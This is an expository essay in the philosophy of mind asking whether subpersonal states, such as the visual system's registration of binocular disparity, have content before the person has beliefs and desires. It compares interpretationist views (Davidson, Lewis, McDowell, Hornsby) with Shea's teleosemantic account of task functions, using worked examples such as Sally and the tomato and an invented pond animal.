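# Do the parts of a mind have content before the whole has beliefs and desires?

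## Content, vehicles and the levels of a mind

Mental content is what a mental state, such as a thought or perception, is about or what it represents as true. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and the weather makes it true or false. In everyday talk, we attribute states with content to whole people. Since the 1950s, cognitive scientists have also attributed them to parts of people. Neuroscientists, for example, describe cells that represent edges, circuits that compute distances and groups of neurons that signal how large a reward will be. Philosophers disagree about how these two kinds of description are related. Some hold that a brain state can be about a distance only because it belongs to a creature with beliefs and desires. Others hold that states of the parts have content first, and that beliefs get their content from them.

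When a person sees a cup as near and reaches for it, the cup casts a slightly different image on each retina because her eyes are a few centimetres apart. The offset between the images, called binocular disparity, varies with the cup's depth relative to the point she is looking at. A mechanism in her visual system measures the offset and computes depth from it. She knows nothing about this, and if someone asks how she can tell that the cup is near, she can only answer that it looks near.

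Disparity alone can produce an impression of depth, as the psychologist Bela Julesz showed with random patterns of black and white dots. Stich (1978) describes the experiment in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. Julesz filled a 100-by-100 grid with dots and showed one copy to each eye. Identical copies looked flat. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to float in front of the rest or sink behind it, depending on whether he had moved it toward the nose or the ears. Because the dots were random, neither pattern by itself held any clue to depth.

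### Content and its vehicle

A representation is a physical thing with a content. The physical thing is called the vehicle, such as ink on a page, a voltage in a chip, or a pattern of firing in a patch of cortex. The same vehicle can carry different contents. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of the string of letters "barn", which also means "child" in Swedish. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, points out that the word "vehicle" conveniently lets people talk about a candidate carrier of content without deciding what it carries, or whether it carries anything. The traditional name for being about something is intentionality, which has no special connection to intentions.

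A state that has content can be in error. A state about the cup's distance, for example, can get the distance wrong, which philosophers call misrepresentation. Psychologists rely heavily on this idea. As Shea observes, correct representation helps to explain why behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. Her hand closes on the cup because her visual system had the distance right.

But whether a state is in error depends on which content it has, and nobody can tell which content it has by examining the vehicle. Julesz's dots lay flat, so the neural activity in his subjects was wrong if it was about how far away the shifted section was, but accurate if it was about the offset between the two retinal images, which was real. The same cells fire in the same way in either case. A theory has a problem of indeterminacy when the facts it relies on fail to single out one content among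 rivals like these.

Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, asks the field's central question, which is what natural facts give a judgement its content. Shea spells out the usual restriction that those facts must not themselves be semantic, mental or normative, since an explanation of aboutness cannot presuppose aboutness. This rules out explaining a judgement's content by how someone interprets it, although that kind of explanation works well for words and instruments. The word "cup" is about cups because of what English speakers think when they use it, and a thermometer's column stands for a temperature because somebody reads it that way. Content that depends on other thoughts in this way is derived. If every representation needed a reader whose thoughts supplied its meaning, the reader's thoughts would need a reader too, so it seems that some content has to be original.

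Causation is the obvious natural relation to try, but if a state is about whatever causes it, misrepresentation is impossible. A theory of content is supposed to account for misrepresentation. Ryder retells an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a cow on a dark night sets off someone's "horse" state. Because the cow caused the state, the causal theory implies that the state means horse-or-cow-on-a-dark-night and is therefore correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and serious naturalistic theories all add something to bare causation or correlation to avoid it.

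### Persons and their parts

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes. The content is a proposition, for instance that the cup is near, and the attitude is the person's stance toward it, such as belief, hope or doubt.

We usually explain what people do by citing their beliefs and desires. She reached for the cup because she wanted tea and believed that the cup was near. In his 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished this personal level of explanation from a sub-personal level of "brains and events in the nervous system". Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, quotes his discussion of pain. Dennett argues that once we have said that a person is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that this made her react, we can explain nothing more in personal terms and must turn to the nervous system. Similarly, the person reaching for the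 cup can say only that it looks near, while a vision scientist could explain much more about why it looks that way to her.

Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, distinguishes personal from subpersonal explanation by direction. Personal explanation runs horizontally, from earlier events to a later one, as when we say that someone reached for a cup because she saw it and wanted it. Subpersonal explanation runs vertically, explaining an ability such as depth perception by the simpler abilities of the person's parts. Psychologists use psychological words for those parts as well as for the person. A typical claim, from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that the early visual system "judges depth from retinal disparity".

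Critics in the tradition of Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle think that only a whole person can judge anything, and that saying a visual system judges explains intelligence by putting more intelligence inside. Dennett's mature reply was that parts of the brain do things similar enough to judging and guessing to justify stretching the words. No regress follows as long as each part is less intelligent than the whole it helps to explain, down to parts so simple that nobody needs psychological words for them. Dennett's view in 1969 is harder to establish. Drayson reads his early book as a defence of describing parts of the brain in psychological words, but *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) finds that he emphatically rejected this practice there and endorsed it by 1978. Hornsby prefers the early Dennett, who she thinks held that no account of the nervous system could explain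 over again what personal explanations explain.

*The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* uses the history of the distinction to separate a thick version from a thin one. The thick version includes a theory of how the levels relate, while the thin version leaves that open. Only the thin version is useful in a dispute about whether the parts of a mind have content, because anyone who defines the personal level as the only place where mental states occur has assumed an answer without arguing for it.

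### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

In 1978 Stich drew a different distinction, between kinds of states rather than kinds of explanations. He separated beliefs from what he named subdoxastic states ("doxastic" means having to do with belief), which carry information and help to produce beliefs without being beliefs. For example, one of Julesz's subjects might have a state that represents a certain dot as lying five seconds of arc further toward the nose on the left retina than its partner does on the right. A vision scientist could have a belief with the same content, which raises the question of how that belief differs from the subject's state.

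The scientist can report her belief and become conscious of it, whereas the subject is aware only of apparent depth. Her belief is also what Stich calls "inferentially promiscuous". She could have inferred it from a colleague's word or an instrument reading, and with suitable further beliefs she could infer almost anything from it, such as that the display needs adjusting. The subject's state leads to a narrow range of beliefs about depth, and very likely no belief can produce it by inference. Stich's two marks of belief are therefore conscious access and inferential integration, which may not always go together. A later discussion with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who can consciously judge that a principle of grammar holds but does not draw the conclusions that follow from it.

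Dennett's distinction differs from Stich's. Stich assumed that beliefs are themselves states of a subsystem, so for him a subpersonal theory mentions beliefs as well as disparity states. Yet "subpersonal state" gradually became the common name for what Stich had called subdoxastic. Drayson describes this change in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*. Fodor uses the word for computational states that match no ordinary attitude, while Martin Davies uses it for any state that computational psychology describes, including those that underlie conscious thought.

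An argument can fail because it uses "subpersonal" in two senses. In Drayson's example, José Bermúdez calls Fodor's theory of thought a hypothesis about subpersonal architecture. He adds that subpersonal states are insulated from conscious evaluation and self-criticism, and concludes that Fodor's theory cannot account for our ability to evaluate our own thinking. This conclusion does not follow, because Fodor's theory is subpersonal in the broad sense, which includes the states that correspond to beliefs, and only states that are subpersonal in the narrow sense are insulated.

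Drayson also warns against inferring that there are two kinds of state because there are two kinds of explanation. A personal and a subpersonal explanation may describe the same state in different ways, much as statistical and classical mechanics can both describe a single system.

Shea stipulates a narrower meaning for "subpersonal". He calls a representation subpersonal when its content does not depend on consciousness, on justifying something for the person, on a role in giving reasons to other people or on a structure like a natural-language sentence's. He explicitly says he does not mean a contrast between the organism and its parts. For a question about parts and wholes, we need the plainer sense, in which a subpersonal state is one that we ascribe to a part of the system and not to the whole. The disparity state in the cup example plausibly counts as subpersonal on all of these definitions,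 so we can argue about it without first agreeing on what the word means.

### What "before" means

"Before" may mean earlier in time. A baby's visual system could respond to disparity before the baby believes anything about cups, and animals with depth vision could have evolved before animals with beliefs. By itself, this order would show only that the vehicles came first. Someone who thinks that content starts with the whole can accept the order and reply that the early activity was not yet about anything.

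"Before" may also mean earlier in the order of discovery, and in that sense the whole comes first. People explained one another by beliefs and desires long before anybody described the brain as storing and transforming information. Stich goes further and treats belief as the "prototype" of representation. On his account, to say that a state of an information-processing system represents that p is to say that it resembles the belief that p in its usual causes, its inferential pattern or its other effects. That makes belief our model for understanding the parts, but it does not follow that the parts depend on belief for their content. Most people have never formed a belief about retinal offsets, yet their disparity states still have their causes and effects.

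The dispute is about a third sense of "before", in which one thing comes before another if the first grounds the second, meaning that the second holds in virtue of the first. In this sense, the law that makes a printed slip worth ten pounds comes before the slip's value, even if the slip is older than the law and children learn about the money years before they learn about the law. Shea draws the same distinction for representation, between what gives a state its content and how we can tell what that content is. So the issue is whether the disparity state is about depth in virtue of the person's beliefs and desires, or whether it could have that content in a creature that had none. On the whole-first view, a part's states have content only given the beliefs and desires of the whole, while on the parts-first view they can have content even if the whole has no beliefs or desires. On either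 view, a naturalist has to explain content at the level where it starts without assuming content at the other level.

### Two questions and the possible answers

Which level's content is more basic is a separate question from whether the same kind of fact fixes content at both levels. On a univocal account it does, and on a two-tier account it doesn't. Two philosophers who agree that the parts' content is more basic can still disagree about this. One may think that biological function fixes the content of both the disparity state and the belief. The other may agree about the disparity state but think that the belief's content depends on what makes best sense of the person as a rational agent.

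| | Univocal: the same kind of fact fixes content at both levels | Two-tier: different kinds of fact fix it |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole's attitudes are more basic** | Interpretation gives the person her beliefs, then gives her visual system its contents by the same method | Interpretation gives the person her beliefs, and the disparity state gets its content from its contribution to them |
| **The parts' content is more basic** | Function fixes the disparity state's content, and function working on such states fixes the belief's | Function fixes the disparity state's content, and interpretation starts from there to fix the belief's |
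| **Neither is more basic** | One account applies to each level separately | Two independent accounts, which someone must then join |

The top row suits interpretationism, the view that a creature has the beliefs and desires that the best rationalising interpretation assigns to it. The middle row suits teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from biological or learned function. Some philosophers' views fit nowhere in the table because they deny that the part has content. Martínez separates the question of what a representation is about from the question of what makes something a representation at all. A person could hold that the disparity state is not a representation, and that it helps to cause a perception of depth without being about anything.

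Several of the positions draw on the language of thought hypothesis, which Fodor defended in 1975. It holds that thinking is computation over inner symbols that combine like words in a sentence. For example, a symbol for the cup and a symbol for nearness can form an inner sentence whose meaning depends on the meanings of those symbols. On this view, believing that the cup is near means having that sentence play the role of a belief in inference and action, and wanting the cup near means having it play the role of a desire.

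The hypothesis gives beliefs vehicles inside the head, but that doesn't settle whether the parts have content first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* entry describes the wider representational theory of mind as explaining the intentionality of attitudes by the semantic properties of inner representations, which suggests that the parts come first. But the inner symbols must get their meaning from something. It could be their history or their links to the world, or it could be their place in the reasoning of the whole person. If it is their place in that reasoning, a defender of the whole-first view could accept every inner sentence that Fodor proposed.

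## The view that the whole's beliefs and desires come first

People who think that content starts with the whole person usually begin with the way beliefs and desires explain what she does. The tea drinker's desire and belief explain why she reached for her cup because they show that reaching was a sensible thing to do. If she had turned round and left the room instead, and nothing else she believed or wanted made sense of it, we would start to doubt that she had wanted tea at all. Content and good sense seem to go together, and that gives philosophers an argument against letting the parts have content of their own:

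1. Anyone who ascribes a content to a state has to respect norms of rationality. For example, a creature should believe what its evidence supports, and do what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do.
2. Those norms govern a creature's attitudes taken together, since no belief gives anyone a reason to act without desires and other beliefs.
3. A subsystem's state, taken alone, stands in no such relations. The state that registers retinal disparity has no evidence to respect and no desires to serve.
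4. So the subsystem's state either borrows its content from the attitudes of the whole creature, or has content only in the sense that we find it useful to talk as if it had.

The argument combines claims from several philosophers. Donald Davidson accepted the first two steps, and *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* credits his work of 1970 with the idea that rationality constrains attitudes as a whole. David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, accepts a version of both steps because he thinks principles of this kind define what belief and desire are. The claims about subsystems come from Hornsby and from John McDowell, whose 1994 essay *The Content of Perceptual Experience* is reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002). Hornsby and McDowell both prefer to describe the content of subsystems as "as if" content rather than borrowed content.

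McDowell also accepts the first step, at least for attitudes. In a passage Drayson quotes, he writes that the concepts of belief and desire belong in explanations that reveal things "to be, or to approximate to being, as they rationally ought to be". But this claim is only about propositional attitudes. If the norms govern only attitudes, it follows that the disparity state is not a belief or a desire, and Stich would agree. To conclude that the state has no content of its own, we must also assume that nothing outside the web of attitudes has content.

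### Radical interpretation

In 1973 Davidson asked what evidence would let someone understand a speaker without knowing anything beforehand about the speaker's language or beliefs. He called this radical interpretation. He developed the idea from W. V. Quine's "radical translation", in which a linguist matches the sentences of an unknown language with sentences of her own language.

Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes Davidson's evidence as facts about which sentences a speaker holds true, or prefers true, in which circumstances. Suppose a woman holds a sentence true whenever rain is falling around her and rejects it otherwise. Her responses fit the explanation that the sentence means it is raining and she notices the rain, but they also fit the explanation that it means the weather is dry and she is always wrong about the weather. Davidson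 concluded in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out what the speaker means and what she believes at the same time.

He used a principle of charity to choose between such stories. The interpreter tries to find the speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" (quoted by Lewis), judged by the interpreter's own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* separates two parts of this principle, coherence among the speaker's beliefs and their correspondence to the world. The woman who is always wrong about the weather might be perfectly coherent, but her beliefs about it fail the test of correspondence.

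Lewis kept the name and widened the problem. He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. The physical facts, which Lewis calls P, include the charge on each particle in Karl's body, the light and sound that reach him, his physical history and what he would have done if things had been different. Lewis states the task as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." He uses the interpreter to ask how physical facts determine mental ones, not to propose a method for discovering them, and he assumes that two Karls who were exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believed. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) defends the theory and attributes several common objections to misunderstandings of how it works.

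Chalmers (2025) writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson restricts his interpreter to behaviour, while Lewis allows all the physical facts. On Kathrin Glüer's reading, reported in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, Davidson restricted the evidence because he thought that people communicate what they mean, so the evidence for it must be open to an ordinary interpreter. The same paper objects that ordinary interpreters miss too much. Bees see ultraviolet, and we wouldn't want to deny that a creature with bee-like eyes had beliefs about ultraviolet colours just because we can't see them. We would use optics to interpret it, and once we allow optics, there seems to be no principled place to stop admitting further evidence.

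Lewis lists six principles that an interpretation should satisfy as far as possible. Four of them concern language. For instance, what a person says should normally show what they believe, and the rules that give their sentences meaning should be reasonably simple. The other two principles would apply even to a creature that had never spoken.

The Rationalization Principle connects attitudes with action. Whatever Karl does should have the highest expected utility, by the beliefs and desires that the interpretation gives him. Write C for his degrees of belief and U for the strength of his desires. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

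EU(*a*) = Σ C(*s* | *a*) × U(*a* and *s*),

where the sum runs over the circumstances *s* that might obtain. Lewis's "behaviour" here means bare bodily movement. That Karl's fingers follow a certain path is part of P, but that he signs a cheque is not, because signing involves intention.

The Principle of Charity connects attitudes with evidence. In its crude form, we attribute our own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever possible. Lewis thinks this is unfair to someone whose life has given him misleading evidence. He proposes instead that a single method of reasoning should lead to roughly our beliefs from our evidence and to roughly Karl's from his. Similarly, a single set of basic values should yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his.

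Lewis prefers to settle Karl's attitudes by these two principles before working out what Karl's sentences mean. At first, he treats speech as more movement to explain. He sees Davidson's problem as only part of this larger one, and suspects that it has no definite answer by itself because it leaves out too much of what Karl does when he isn't talking.

P describes the wiring of Karl's brain, but the procedure uses only the facts in P about his movements and his history of evidence. Pautz (2021) discusses Blockhead, an insentient robot that looks and acts like a human being but runs on a giant look-up table. P would include the table, but neither rationalisation nor charity depends on how a creature produces its movements. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis gave inner states a larger role. He said that an interpretation should cover Karl's whole kind and should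 assign attitudes to people according to their physical states, perhaps by identifying an attitude with a partial physical state. A state of Karl's brain can then be the belief that he is a fool because it plays the role of that belief in most human beings, even if it plays an unusual role in him.

Lewis draws a comparison with the Texas Instruments 58C calculator. A certain hardware state of a 58C, even a defective one, counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. The example partly supports the whole-first view, since the register's content depends on how the whole machine works. But it also raises a difficulty for the view, since a calculator has no beliefs or desires. A defender of the view would have to say that the designers and users supply the content.

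### Tomato or mud

Pautz gives a case that shows how much an interpreter needs charity. Sally is an ancestor of ours who lived before language. She sees a ripe tomato hanging in front of her and picks it. Two of her inner states, s1 and s2, link her seeing the tomato to her reaching for it, as a belief and a desire typically do. An interpreter has to say what s1 and s2 are about.

Suppose Sally is 90 per cent sure of whatever s1 is about. Suppose also that eating what she wants is worth 10 to her, reaching and finding nothing is worth −1, and staying still is worth 0.

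| | Tomato interpretation | Mud interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (s1) | A tomato is there | A chunk of mud is there |
| Desire (s2) | I will eat a tomato | I will eat a chunk of mud |
| Expected utility of reaching | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 |
| Expected utility of staying still | 0 | 0 |
| What she should do | Reach | Reach |
| Belief fits what she sees | Yes | No |
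| Desire fits values we could share | Yes | Hardly |

Reaching is equally rational on both interpretations, because the formula depends on degrees of belief and strengths of desire, and replacing tomatoes with mud changes none of those numbers. Watching Sally for longer doesn't help decide between them either. If she walks past a puddle without tasting the mud, the mud interpreter can say that she took it for tomato. He can swap "tomato" and "mud" throughout her beliefs and desires. On this interpretation, Sally mistakes each for the other and craves mud, but every movement she makes is still the best thing for her to do. Her beliefs and desires also stay consistent, so the demand for coherence doesn't rule the interpretation out.

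Charity counts against the mud interpretation. Sally is looking at something red and round, which gives her a reason to believe that something red and round is there and no reason to believe that it is mud. On the mud interpretation, she ignores this evidence and wants to eat something that we can't see any point in eating. Pautz distinguishes structural rationality, such as fitting means to ends, from substantive rationality, such as responding to reasons, and Sally would be failing at the second. On Lewis's version of charity, whether this interpretation is charitable depends on Sally's past. If every tomato she had ever opened had been full of mud, any sensible method of reasoning would lead her to expect mud, and it would be charitable to say that she did.

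Charity rules out mad interpretations well, but it is less clear that it is enough to choose between sane ones. Sally could reasonably believe either that a tomato is there or that a juicy red fruit is there. Pautz raises a harder case, set later, when Sally can do arithmetic. Her inner symbol for "plus" might stand for addition, or for a function that agrees with addition except for a few numbers too large for her ever to compute. Nothing she is disposed to do distinguishes the two interpretations, and it isn't obvious which norm of rationality would.

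In 1974 Lewis was optimistic, saying that if somebody proved to him that two quite different interpretations of Karl satisfied every constraint perfectly, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints". By 1983 he had added that if several schemes of interpretation tie for best, what Karl believes and means is indeterminate to the extent that they conflict.

Sally's case also shows how an inner state could get its content from the whole. The state s1 is about a tomato because the best interpretation of Sally assigns her a belief about a tomato, and s1 is the state that plays the role of that belief. Her disparity states don't play the role of any of her attitudes, so interpreting her doesn't directly give them content. They could get content from the whole only indirectly, through what they contribute to her beliefs about depth, and neither of Lewis's principles describes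 how this would work.

### "As if" content

McDowell denies that such states have any content to account for. His first example is the frog, whose visual system does very little processing. It reacts to any small moving speck and sends a signal to whatever part of the frog controls its movements. Physiologists describe this as the eye telling the brain where the speck is. Their findings also affect what we should say about the frog itself. They suggest that it learns at most that something bug-like is at a certain place, though we might suppose from watching it eat that it sees bugs.

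McDowell accepts all of that, but thinks only the description of the frog is literally true. The frog really does become informed that something is there. Devices in its eye convert light into nerve signals, and what happens next depends on the structure of those signals, which mean nothing to the system that handles them. He borrows Dennett's phrase "syntactic engine" for this system, because it responds to the form of its signals and not to anything they are about. He says animals are semantic engines, and that this description is intelligible because they live competently in an environment.

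He insists that calling the inner content "as if" does not disparage cognitive science. We couldn't understand how a frog copes if we found only uniform jelly inside it. Nobody knows how to connect its inner mechanism with its competence except by describing the mechanism as if it interpreted signs and gave orders. The physiology limits how a scientist can describe the mechanism, since it shows how little interpreting a frog's eye could even seem to do.

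According to McDowell, this talk gives us an enabling explanation of real content, not a constitutive one. An enabling explanation says what makes something possible, and a constitutive one says what it consists in. The processing of disparity makes it possible for the woman to see that her cup is near, but her seeing it does not consist in having access to the results of that processing, because she is in touch with the cup and not with the inside of her head. McDowell is objecting to an early proposal of Dennett's, that conscious experience is our access to some of the content our inner systems pass around. Elton (2000), in *Consciousness*, replies that Dennett sharply distinguished the personal and sub-personal levels, and that we can see this once we understand what he meant by ascribing content below the level of the person.

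McDowell also warns that building real content out of merely "as if" content makes the real content fragile. He is right, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks the inner content was real to begin with. His case therefore depends on the claim that the visual system is only a syntactic engine. If the signals mean nothing *to* the visual system, then it understands nothing, but it doesn't follow that the signals are *about* nothing. A parts-first theorist can agree that no part of the brain understands anything and still hold that some brain states are about depth, and are wrong when the depth is different.

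Hornsby reaches "as if" by thinking about action. Suppose a woman's hand moves because she is trying to move it, and a philosopher identifies her trying with an event in a bit of her brain. Hornsby asks whether this bit of brain moves the hand directly or indirectly. If it moves the hand directly, it acts at a distance, as in telekinesis. If it moves the hand indirectly, it would have to know how the hand responds to something else that it can move directly, and a bit of brain doesn't know this. She thinks Descartes had the same trouble when he placed the soul at the pineal gland. The mistake in both cases was to look for agency where there is no agent, because only a person moves her hand for a reason.

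Hornsby concludes that the personal level is autonomous. Explanations by reasons are complete in their own terms, and brain science has the different job of finding out what in our brains lets us recognise faces or follow a conversation. Scientists doing that job can usefully treat a subsystem as if it had beliefs. Hornsby's word processor behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it believes nothing. She complains that the later Dennett could no longer draw this contrast once he came to treat the beliefs of persons as the product of a useful stance too, because "as if" would then apply to everybody's beliefs.

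Hornsby anticipates her physicalist opponent's reply that no part of the brain has to do what the person does, and that a person's moving her hand may be made up of events none of which is an action. But even if Hornsby is right about agency, her argument shows only that no part of the brain is an agent, and a state can be about depth without being an agent. Hornsby herself grants that scientists may posit states with representational content without supposing that it is the kind of content that persons' states have. So she denies that the visual system has beliefs, but she doesn't need the stronger claim that nothing in it represents anything.

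### Animals and infants

A frog catching a fly and a baby reaching for a bottle both seem to represent things around them, but it is hard to believe that either has a system of attitudes subject to norms of rationality. If they represent things without such a system, a state can have content without being subject to those norms, and the argument's first step is false.

Davidson accepted that only speakers have propositional attitudes. Pautz points out that on this view Sally has no beliefs or desires. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that if we think of a person as a reflective agent who can answer for her actions, explanations at the personal level would similarly seem not to apply to infants or animals. Davidson's position is consistent, but he cannot say that Sally picked the tomato because she wanted to eat it.

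Because Lewis interprets a creature's attitudes before its language, he requires only that its beliefs and desires be coherent enough to make one course of action better than another. Sally clearly meets this condition, and a baby who reaches for a bottle, stops when it is empty and cries for another probably does too. The frog is a more doubtful case, because it snaps at any passing speck, and attributing a belief and a desire to it adds little to an explanation of why.

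McDowell gives up the requirement for frogs. He credits them with literal content because of how they live, without mentioning anything they ought to believe. This answers the objection but changes the view, since the whole animal and its way of life now come first, rather than its beliefs and desires. The reason for denying content to the parts must now be that they, unlike animals, don't live in an environment. It can no longer be that they stand outside the web of reasons, since the frog may stand outside it too. Hornsby is more cautious. She allows that biology may need its own distinction between the animal and what goes on inside it, but says that this would have a different point from the distinction between persons and their parts, as long as explanations of animal behaviour don't cite beliefs and desires.

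### Are the data already intentional?

Interpretation starts from what a creature perceives and does. We said that Sally saw a red, round thing and picked a tomato, and both descriptions already involve content. If an interpreter needs such descriptions before assigning any beliefs, then some content comes before belief.

Davidson's evidence is open to this charge because holding a sentence true is itself an attitude. He could reply that he never promised evidence free of all attitudes. He excluded detailed information about what speakers believe and intend, and an interpreter can often tell that someone holds a sentence true before knowing what the sentence means. That is a fair answer if the aim is to understand how belief and meaning fit together, but it won't satisfy a naturalist who wants to know where content comes from.

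Lewis tries to keep content out of the data by describing action as bodily movement and Karl's history of evidence in physical terms. The first looks feasible, but the second is harder because much of what reaches Karl's senses is not evidence *for Karl*. For example, the offset between his two retinal images is one of the physical facts, and his brain responds to it, but we shouldn't attribute beliefs about it to him on the basis of the principle of charity.

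Pautz illustrates the difficulty with the example of Sally, who has a hidden mechanism that detects when exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand lie before her and makes her scratch her head. An interpreter could rationalise the scratching by attributing to her a belief that there are that many grains and a desire to scratch whenever there are. But Sally has no idea how many grains there are. To her it just looks like a lot of sand. Pautz concludes that interpretation must start partly from conscious experience, because Sally's reasons come from her experience.

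Lewis could reply that charity gives Sally the beliefs we would have had in her place, and that we wouldn't have known the number either. If being in her place means being hit by the same light and having the same mechanism, that doesn't rule out our knowing the number. If it means having things look to us as they look to her, we are relying on the content of her perception. He could instead let the interpretation as a whole decide what counts as her evidence, but then charity constrains the interpretation less. We could rule out mud partly because we took what Sally saw as settled.

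Some defenders of interpretation accept this circularity. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that an interpreter has to be sensitive to truth and content from the start, and treats the circularity as part of a non-reductive view. McDowell and Hornsby don't try to derive content from facts that don't involve content either. For them, the objection would matter only if the data included the content of a *part*, and seeing and picking are things that Sally does, not her visual cortex. So far, the objection implies that a creature's perceptions have content before its beliefs do, but not that its parts have content before the whole creature does.

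A naturalist still has to explain why Sally's perception is about something red and round. Pautz uses Sally to illustrate the theory of Robert Williams, who answers that she is in an inner physical state whose biological function is to be caused by round things that reflect red light. Williams calls the content of perception and action "source intentionality". He holds that biological functions fix this content, and he interprets her beliefs and desires only after it is fixed.

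## The view that the parts have content first

If biological function can settle what Sally perceives before anyone interprets her beliefs, it might also settle what the states inside her visual system represent. Someone who thinks the parts have content first must explain what makes a disparity state represent depth, without appealing to what Sally believes or wants. Shea's 2018 theory is the most developed attempt. He looks for an outcome that a creature reliably brings about, a history that explains why it does so, and inner states whose links with the world explain how it does so.

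Most earlier philosophers began with beliefs and desires, and tested theories of content against intuition. Shea thinks this led to an impasse, because the intuitions conflicted and often came from the theories they were used to test. He begins with subpersonal states instead. People may have some authority about what their own thoughts mean, but nobody has much reason to trust a hunch about what a cell in the retina means. For Shea, a theory of the content of such states succeeds if it shows why we can explain a creature's behaviour better by mentioning contents than by leaving them out. He allows that the content of beliefs may have a different source.

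On Shea's view, content depends on which correlations between inner states and the world helped a creature to succeed. These are causal facts, and they would hold even if nobody ever tried to explain the creature. This distinguishes the view from interpretation, though the two may sound alike because Davidson and Lewis also let content depend on what makes sense of behaviour.

### Task functions

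If someone nudges the table while the tea drinker is reaching for her cup, her hand changes course and still reaches it. When experimenters shifted a target during a rapid eye movement, the person reaching for it didn't notice, but the hand still corrected its path. Shea calls an outcome robust if a system produces it in response to a range of different inputs, and under a range of external conditions that bear on whether it succeeds. A ball that shook itself continually would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere, but that outcome wouldn't be robust in Shea's sense, because the ball would shake in the same way whatever happened to it.

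We can't tell from robustness which outcomes are successes, so Shea turns to history. He calls an outcome stabilised if producing it in the past helps to explain why the system still produces it. The three stabilising processes he recognises are natural selection, learning from feedback and persistence. People learn from feedback when they put on goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees. They miss a target by nearly that much at first, but learn to reach it again over a series of attempts. Persistence works because an organism that survives by behaving in a certain way keeps its disposition to behave that way. For example, an *E. coli* bacterium swims straight until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles at random into a new direction. Tumbling has kept it alive, which partly explains why it still tumbles.

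Shea lists particular processes because a general formula counts too many effects as functions. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Critics responded with the example of a leak in a gas hose that poisons everyone who comes near enough to mend it. The poisoning explains why the leak is still there, but we wouldn't say that poisoning people is its function.

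A task function is an outcome that is both robust and stabilised. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation, but Shea sets it aside because the resulting content derives from the designer's intentions. The three natural processes that stabilise outcomes usually favour the same ones. When a mountain chickadee finds its way back to hidden food, it does something that selection favoured, that it has learned to do, and that has kept it alive. But learning can also stabilise an outcome that the other two processes don't favour. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its own brain, and it then has a task function that does nothing for its survival and harms its chances of reproducing. These are outcomes of the whole animal's behaviour, but Shea can explain what makes them task functions without attributing beliefs or desires to the animal.

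### Shadows and food

Shea then asks how inner states help the animal to perform its task functions. A state carries information about a condition if the probability of the condition, given the state, differs from its probability overall:

P(condition | state) ≠ P(condition).

He adds that the correlation must hold for a single underlying reason throughout the region where the animal uses it, so that it isn't luck when the correlation holds in a new case. But any inner state correlates with many things, and we can't just choose the strongest correlation. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, mentions a state that correlates roughly with predators and more closely with a pattern of shadow on the retina, although predators are the more plausible content.

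An invented example, with invented numbers, shows how his theory deals with this. A small pond animal eats insects that float on the surface. When the light above it dims or a ripple reaches it, an inner signal comes on, and the animal swims up, correcting for the current, and snaps. It used to snap at random, but each snap that brought food strengthened the link from the signal to snapping. Here are 1,000 moments of its adult life.

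| Overhead | Moments | Signal on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shadow and food | 140 | 130 |
| Shadow without food | 60 | 50 |
| Food without shadow | 60 | 10 |
| Neither | 740 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **200** |

A shadow is present in 200 of these moments, because both leaves and insects cast shadows. Food is also present in 200 of the moments. When the signal is on, the probability of a shadow rises from 20 to 90 per cent, and the probability of food from 20 to 70 per cent. If the strongest correlation fixed the content, the signal would be about shadows.

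If a meal provides 3 units of energy and a trip to the surface uses 1, the average trip gains 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1 units, so the habit is beneficial overall. But each of the 50 trips to a shadow without food loses 1 unit, and each of the 10 trips to food without a shadow gains 2. Food therefore reinforced the habit, whether or not there was a shadow.

Getting food is therefore a task function of the animal, and we can explain in two ways how the animal performs it. We can say that the signal correlates with shadows, but then we must add that 140 of the 200 shadows come with food to explain why swimming toward shadows gets the animal food. We can instead say that the signal correlates with food, which needs no such addition. Shea says that the correlation with shadows plays a mediated role in the explanation and the correlation with food an unmediated one. On his theory, a state represents a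 condition if its correlation with that condition plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions, so the signal represents food.

He also offers a fallible test, which is to imagine strengthening or weakening one correlation while holding everything else fixed. If the signal came on at every shadow and at no other time, the animal would make 200 trips and get 140 meals, as it does now. If the signal came on whenever there was food and at no other time, it would get 200 meals from 200 trips. If shadows were no more likely than usual when the signal was on, but food was still there 70 per cent of the time, the animal would lose nothing.

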